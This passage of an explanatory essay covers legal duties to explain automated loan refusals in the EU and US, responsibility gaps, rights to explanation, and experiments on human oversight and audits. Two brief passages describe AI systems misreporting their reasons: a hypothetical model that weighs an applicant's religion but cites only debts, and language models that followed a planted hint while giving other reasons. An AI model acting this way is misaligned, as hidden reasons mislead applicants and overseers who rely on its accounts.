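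The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the lender puts its network into service in November 2027 and never redesigns it, applicants may never get an Article 86 explanation. It is unclear whether retraining the same network on newer loans would count as a significant design change. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called the exemption for existing systems "a loophole" in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*.

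### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The duty is the same whether a person, a formula or a network made the decision. The central rule, quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, is that the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

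The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The reasons it gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. The CFPB thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

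A lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose a factor even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of a car, but it does not have to justify using that factor.

To pick the principal reasons from a scoring system, the lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The CFPB accepts the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. Applied to the lender's old formula, the two can give quite different reasons. Suppose the averages are as follows:

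| Comparison group | Average income, debt share and years in job | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50,000, 0.3 and 5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 50,000, 0.5 and 3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |

Debt is the main reason for the refusal if she is compared with the first group, but not a reason at all if she is compared with the second, because people who only just passed had as much debt as she did. The CFPB accepts either method, so the lender can choose which explanation she receives. SHAP depends on a baseline in the same way and gives identical figures for a formula of this kind.

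### Does the guidance on complex algorithms still stand?

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific reasons for denying credit even when they use complex algorithms, and that not understanding their own models was no excuse. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders using AI that the checklist of reasons on its sample forms would often not be enough, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

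The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the official notice as saying that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final". National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* says that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, again holding lenders that use machine learning fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. This may be a mistaken reference to the 2022 circular, which has a very similar number and subject.

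The lender's duty is the same with or without the circulars, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Neither the Act nor the regulation contains an exception for models that are hard to understand. Without the circulars, though, lenders have less warning of how the regulator would treat a vague or doubtful reason.

The CFPB has also amended Regulation B itself. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", which concerned neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. They also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons, but comparing refusal rates between groups now carries less weight under Regulation B.

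### Three letters to the same applicant

Suppose the network refuses the applicant in the EU without any human involvement, and she asks for an explanation. The lender changes her debt share, reruns the network and finds that she would have passed at 0.35. It could write:

> Our system refused your application automatically. It used the 20 facts listed overleaf to estimate whether you would repay. We recorded that your debts take up 50% of your income. If they had taken up 35% and nothing else had changed, we would have approved the loan. You can tell us your view, contest the result and ask a member of staff to review the decision.

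If a loan officer had made the decision after seeing the score, Article 86 would require a different letter once it has practical effect:

> A loan officer refused your application. She used an AI system that estimates whether applicants will repay, and your score was below our usual limit. She gave this score more weight than any other information. She also considered your letter about your new job, but decided it did not outweigh the score.

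An American lender could send something much shorter:

> We are unable to approve your application. Our principal reasons are your ratio of debt to income, your length of employment and your income.

The American letter would also need a standard notice about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Because a data broker supplied the debt figure, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require the lender to disclose that it used outside information. If the lender had relied on a credit score, it would also have to disclose the score and, normally, up to four key factors that lowered it. Those factors do not replace the reasons for the refusal.

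If the broker had reported her debts wrongly, she could spot the error in the first European letter, because it states the recorded figure. The CJEU noted that her right to check this figure comes from the general right of access to her data, not from the right to an explanation. The American letter mentions her debts but doesn't give the figure, so she would have to find it elsewhere.

### Where the designers' lack of understanding gets in the way

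To comply with these laws, the lender needs to understand how the finished network reached its output, but it doesn't have to say why training produced that network rather than another. It doesn't have to know how debt came to matter so much, or mention that 20 of 50 equally accurate networks would have approved the applicant.

The American letter may be the hardest to get right, although it looks the easiest to write. A scoring formula gives each factor its own points, but the network does not, so the lender would have to calculate substitutes with an attribution method such as SHAP. Different attribution methods can rank the same facts in different orders. The CFPB gives two example methods for choosing the reasons and accepts others if their results are "substantially similar". Both examples start from points for each factor, so they produce no results for the network that the lender could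 use as a comparison. Even a lender that followed a careful procedure might be unable to prove that it had named the principal reasons.

The European letter avoids part of this difficulty because the lender can check the statement about debt by running the network once. But if a court asked for the principles behind the refusal, the engineers could offer only a summary, and they could not show that it matched what the network does. The loan officer can describe in her letter how she used the score, but if the applicant asks why the score was low, she has to rely on the same engineers.

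Using a language model would not solve the problem, even though it can write any of these letters in seconds. If the model refused an applicant partly because of her religion but cited only her debts, an American lender that copied its reasons would leave out a factor the model had considered. The lender would also have broken the ban on religious discrimination without knowing it.

The rules described here make an opaque model riskier to use, because the lender must sign a statement of reasons that its own engineers may be unable to confirm. They do not ban any type of model, although Dario Amodei wrote that the law keeps opaque models out of mortgage assessment. With the four-number formula, the clerk could write all three letters from one sheet of paper, but in the United States the lender would still have to choose a comparison group.

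## Responsibility and oversight when nobody can explain the decision

The law requires the lender to give the applicant reasons, but it leaves open who deserves blame if refusing her was a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. The 2016 map listed this problem under traceability and drew on an argument by the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary objects. If a man burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way, he is to blame, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the blame passes to the manufacturer. In both cases, it falls on whoever had control. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

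1. It is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it.
2. She has enough control only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives in light of them, so she must be able to foresee roughly what the machine will do.
3. The people who make and operate some learning machines cannot foresee this.
4. It is therefore unfair to blame any of them for some of the harm that these machines do.

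One of his examples is a lift system that keeps adjusting its settings to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs his company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their settings since the sale. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so this one isn't a defect.

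The third premise is more convincing for the lifts than for the lender's network, which stopped changing when training ended. The lender cannot predict which sorts of applicant the network will wrongly refuse, but it can estimate the number of mistaken refusals. Suppose the network would have refused some past borrowers, a fifth of whom repaid their loans. If new applicants resemble those borrowers, the lender should expect about 200 of every 1,000 refusals to be mistakes.

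Matthias rejects this kind of answer, arguing that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors can still happen, and the figure does not help us decide who is responsible for them. But people are often responsible for risks even when they could not have known who would be harmed. A driver who speeds past a school does not know which child he might hit, and we do not accept that as an excuse.

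### Answering for the decision to use the system

Matthias says in a footnote that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. Later writers have made the point about blame one of the main replies to him. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads when she knows that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less say in such decisions. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* notes that using an unpredictable system may be negligent if the user can foresee that it could lead to danger.

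Under this reply, the amount of blame depends on the available alternatives. Matthias also discusses a system for detecting lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, where patients may have to choose between an opaque diagnosis and none. The lender, however, still has the old formula as an alternative.

The reply also doesn't cover someone who took every reasonable precaution. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that such cases will occur, just as bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. They think society can tolerate this with AI if the risk is as low as technology allows and no group bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. They also don't want engineers alone to settle it, and note that courts judging medical negligence have become less willing to rely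 only on what doctors consider reasonable.

### Blame is not the only thing that can be missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias's problem the culpability gap and distinguish it from three others. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own conduct to each other, as when a doctor who used an AI system to make a diagnosis cannot tell the patient the reasons for it. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an account of official decisions, for example because a private contractor won't disclose how its software works. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or cannot fulfil it.

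A good explanation would help the doctor, but it may do little for the other gaps. If experts need months to explain a crash, their explanation does not show that anyone could have prevented it. Conversely, a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon into a town is culpable for the civilians it kills, even if nobody ever explains why it fired. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore conclude that explainable systems are neither sufficient nor necessary to close these gaps.

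They propose instead that organisations arrange each system so that at least one person understands what it can and cannot do, and knows that she may have to answer for it. The lender could appoint such a person before it starts using the network. She would need the test results and the authority to withdraw the network, but she would not need to know what the 12,301 parameters do.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and divides it into gaps in knowledge and misalignments of control. The distinction applies to the lender, which can switch off its network at any time but cannot say what rules the network follows.

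### Accepting responsibility in advance

An organisation can also promise to pay for mistakes regardless of fault. The applicant would then be compensated without anyone having to prove negligence, but this may not prevent the next mistake. Suppose a lender pays €300 for each of 200 mistaken refusals a year, or €60,000 in total. If better testing would halve the mistakes, it would save €30,000 a year in compensation but cost €50,000, so the lender saves money by leaving the network as it is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make the same complaint about companies that can easily afford their fines.

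In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) argue that people should accept moral responsibility as well as costs. In their main example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign. He has disagreed with it before and been wrong, so he defers to it and recommends no biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. On one view, nobody did wrong, because using the more accurate system was good practice. On another, held by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, whoever delegates a task remains responsible for the result.

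Lang and colleagues suggest that the clinicians, the hospital, the programmers and their company should each voluntarily accept a share of the responsibility, although none of them is strictly to blame. The patient's family would then have people who owe them an answer. But anyone can decline, especially after a death. A hospital could reduce this problem by agreeing the shares with its supplier before it uses the system.

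### Can a good record replace an explanation?

If people can take responsibility for a system without being able to explain it, its results may matter more than how it reached them. Lang and colleagues cite the philosopher Alex London, who in 2019 compared opaque AI with ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. A doctor's overall impression of a patient is often as hard for anyone else to inspect as an opaque system's decision.

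Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. For a long time, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible because their theory of cancer predicted that this would reduce recurrences, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than those who did not. The lesson is to test a medical AI system for a specific use, as regulators do with drugs, and to use it only for that.

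The comparison with aspirin supports using an opaque diagnostic system that has passed such trials, but it is weaker for loans. A patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, while a lender and an applicant have partly opposed interests. Being refused a loan can also feel like a judgement on one's conduct, unlike taking aspirin.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, give a more general defence of trust without transparency. They write about computer simulations, which perform too many steps for any person to check. In their view, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from four sources:

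- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Some of this carries over to the lender's network, since the lender can compare predictions with repayments and keep a record of failures. But scientists can usually check a simulation against the equations it was built from, and there are no such equations for creditworthiness. Checking whether models agree is more useful, but here it weakens the lender's case, because 30 of 50 equally accurate networks refused the applicant and 20 approved her. The network may be reliable overall even though the evidence for this result is poor.

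Others doubt that accuracy should decide the matter even in medicine. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge that preferring interpretable systems to more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice", partly by arguing that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret. Suppose doctors alone are right in 85% of cases, an opaque system in 95% and an interpretable one in 92%. If doctors follow the opaque system in only half of their cases, they will be right about 90% of the time, less often than if they always followed the interpretable one.

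### Why people need to know the rules

The network's reliability gives the lender a reason to trust it, but gives the applicant nothing to act on. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest and execute a man who never learns the charge or the rules of the court. Vredenburgh (2022) uses the story in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people have a moral right to an explanation from powerful institutions they cannot realistically avoid.

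She bases this right on "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them and challenging mistakes. Each of these requires knowing what the rules are. To plan, people need to know what generally leads to the outcome an institution wants, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. To challenge a decision, they also need to know why the institution considers its rules appropriate.

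Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness, for example from an audit, would not be enough. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, so they might not realise that a "red" score was worth challenging.

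Her other example shows how little an explanation may need to contain. An Australian system looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The system would assume she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported no income. Anyone who knows the method can see the mistake without knowing who chose the method or what happened in a particular case.

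Vredenburgh accepts that explanations must not burden institutions too much, so she asks only for a general description of the rules. For a neural network, this could come from a simpler model that imitates it, which she thinks would add little burden. This is the weakest step in her argument, because she also holds that false explanations are useless or harmful, and a simple imitation of the lender's network may be wrong about the applicant's case. Her argument may therefore give the lender more reason to return to a readable model than to explain the network.

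Cordasco and Véliz object in a 2026 article that self-advocacy alone cannot justify a general right to explanation. An explanation that supports self-advocacy has to be true and open to checking. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when a decision-maker has to discover the right criteria instead of stating them in advance. This is partly true of lending, because lenders look for criteria in old loans. But simple models often predict noisy outcomes such as repayment nearly as well as complex models do, so the loss of accuracy may be small. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that institutions sometimes owe full explanations for other reasons, such as legality, fairness and trust.

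Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and proposes judging these systems by their outcomes instead. This approach would protect applicants as a group if someone measured the right outcomes, but it would not help Behm decide whether to complain.

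### People cannot always explain themselves either

Another objection is that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, as John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). A judge explains a sentence in terms of beliefs and aims, and nobody asks her to describe what her neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations at a similar level should be enough for an algorithm.

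People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. 40% of them chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. The language models that followed a planted hint and then gave other reasons behaved in much the same way.

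This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the retired credit officer's reasons were a transparent record of his thinking. But giving reasons also commits people to treating similar cases alike. If the officer said he refused the applicant because her debts took up half her income, she could ask why he approved a neighbour with the same debts. He would then have to find a relevant difference or change his mind, even if his original reason was a rationalisation. A list of SHAP scores doesn't commit the lender to anything about the neighbour.

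There are also reasons to ask more of a machine than of a person. The network handles every application the lender receives, so a fault in it can affect far more people than one loan officer's quirk. The lender can also run the same application through the network a thousand times with small changes, which it could not do with an officer. Vredenburgh's argument avoids the double standard because it applies equally to bureaucracies in which people make the decisions.

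### Do explanations help people catch a model's errors?

Many organisations respond to these problems by having a person check the system's output. But as *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* notes, the overseer may not understand the system, may be too slow to intervene, or may trust the machine too much. Explanations are supposed to improve the overseer's understanding and reduce excessive trust, but experiments give only limited evidence that they do.

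Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with 3,800 participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). The participants estimated the prices of New York flats using a model based on either two or eight facts about each flat. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who saw a formula were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

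*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, tested whether explanations help people work with a model that is about as accurate as they are. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and answering questions from a law school entrance exam. On some tasks, people working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone, but explanations did not add to this benefit. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

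In a later experiment with a more realistic task, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians, including doctors and nurse practitioners, to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, and the explanations were images highlighting the areas the model relied on.

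| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and this difference could have been due to chance. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. The results for the standard model are consistent with this claim, but they give little reassurance to a hospital that needs its staff to notice a bad model.

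Explanations worked much better in the experiment with wolves and huskies, where students saw that a classifier was relying on snow. Anyone can tell that snow is a bad reason to classify an animal as a wolf. But a loan officer who reads "debt −0.8" sees a sensible reason, even if the debt figure is wrong or the network gives it too much weight.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) proposes avoiding systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the output. Opaque systems could still support high-stakes decisions if people remained able to explain what they decided. For instance, a loan officer could write down her decision and reasons before seeing the network's score. The reasons would then be her own, but the lender would save much less time than if she only checked the network's output.

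### What an audit can establish

An auditor can measure how often the lender's network is wrong, compare refusal rates between groups, and test whether changing one fact changes the decision, all without understanding how the network works. She can also check that the lender uses the version she tested. Outside tests like these revealed that the pneumonia detector was recognising hospitals.

Such tests are less informative about rare errors. If an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no serious error, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. A system that handles 100,000 cases a year could still make up to 100 serious errors. That may be acceptable for a system that recommends films, but not for one that identifies suspects from photographs, where a single error could send an innocent person to prison.

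Small groups cause a similar problem. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 people in a test are self-employed and the network is wrong about ten of them. Its measured error rate for the self-employed is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. With testing alone, the auditor also has to guess that the self-employed are worth checking. Understanding the model could suggest what to check.

An audit also goes out of date when the model or the applicants change, so the lender would have to repeat it at intervals.

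Even a perfect audit of the lender's network could not show whether the applicant was wrongly refused. But once an audit shows that a fifth of refusals are wrong, the lender cannot call the next wrong refusal unforeseeable, and it has to defend its decision to keep using the network.
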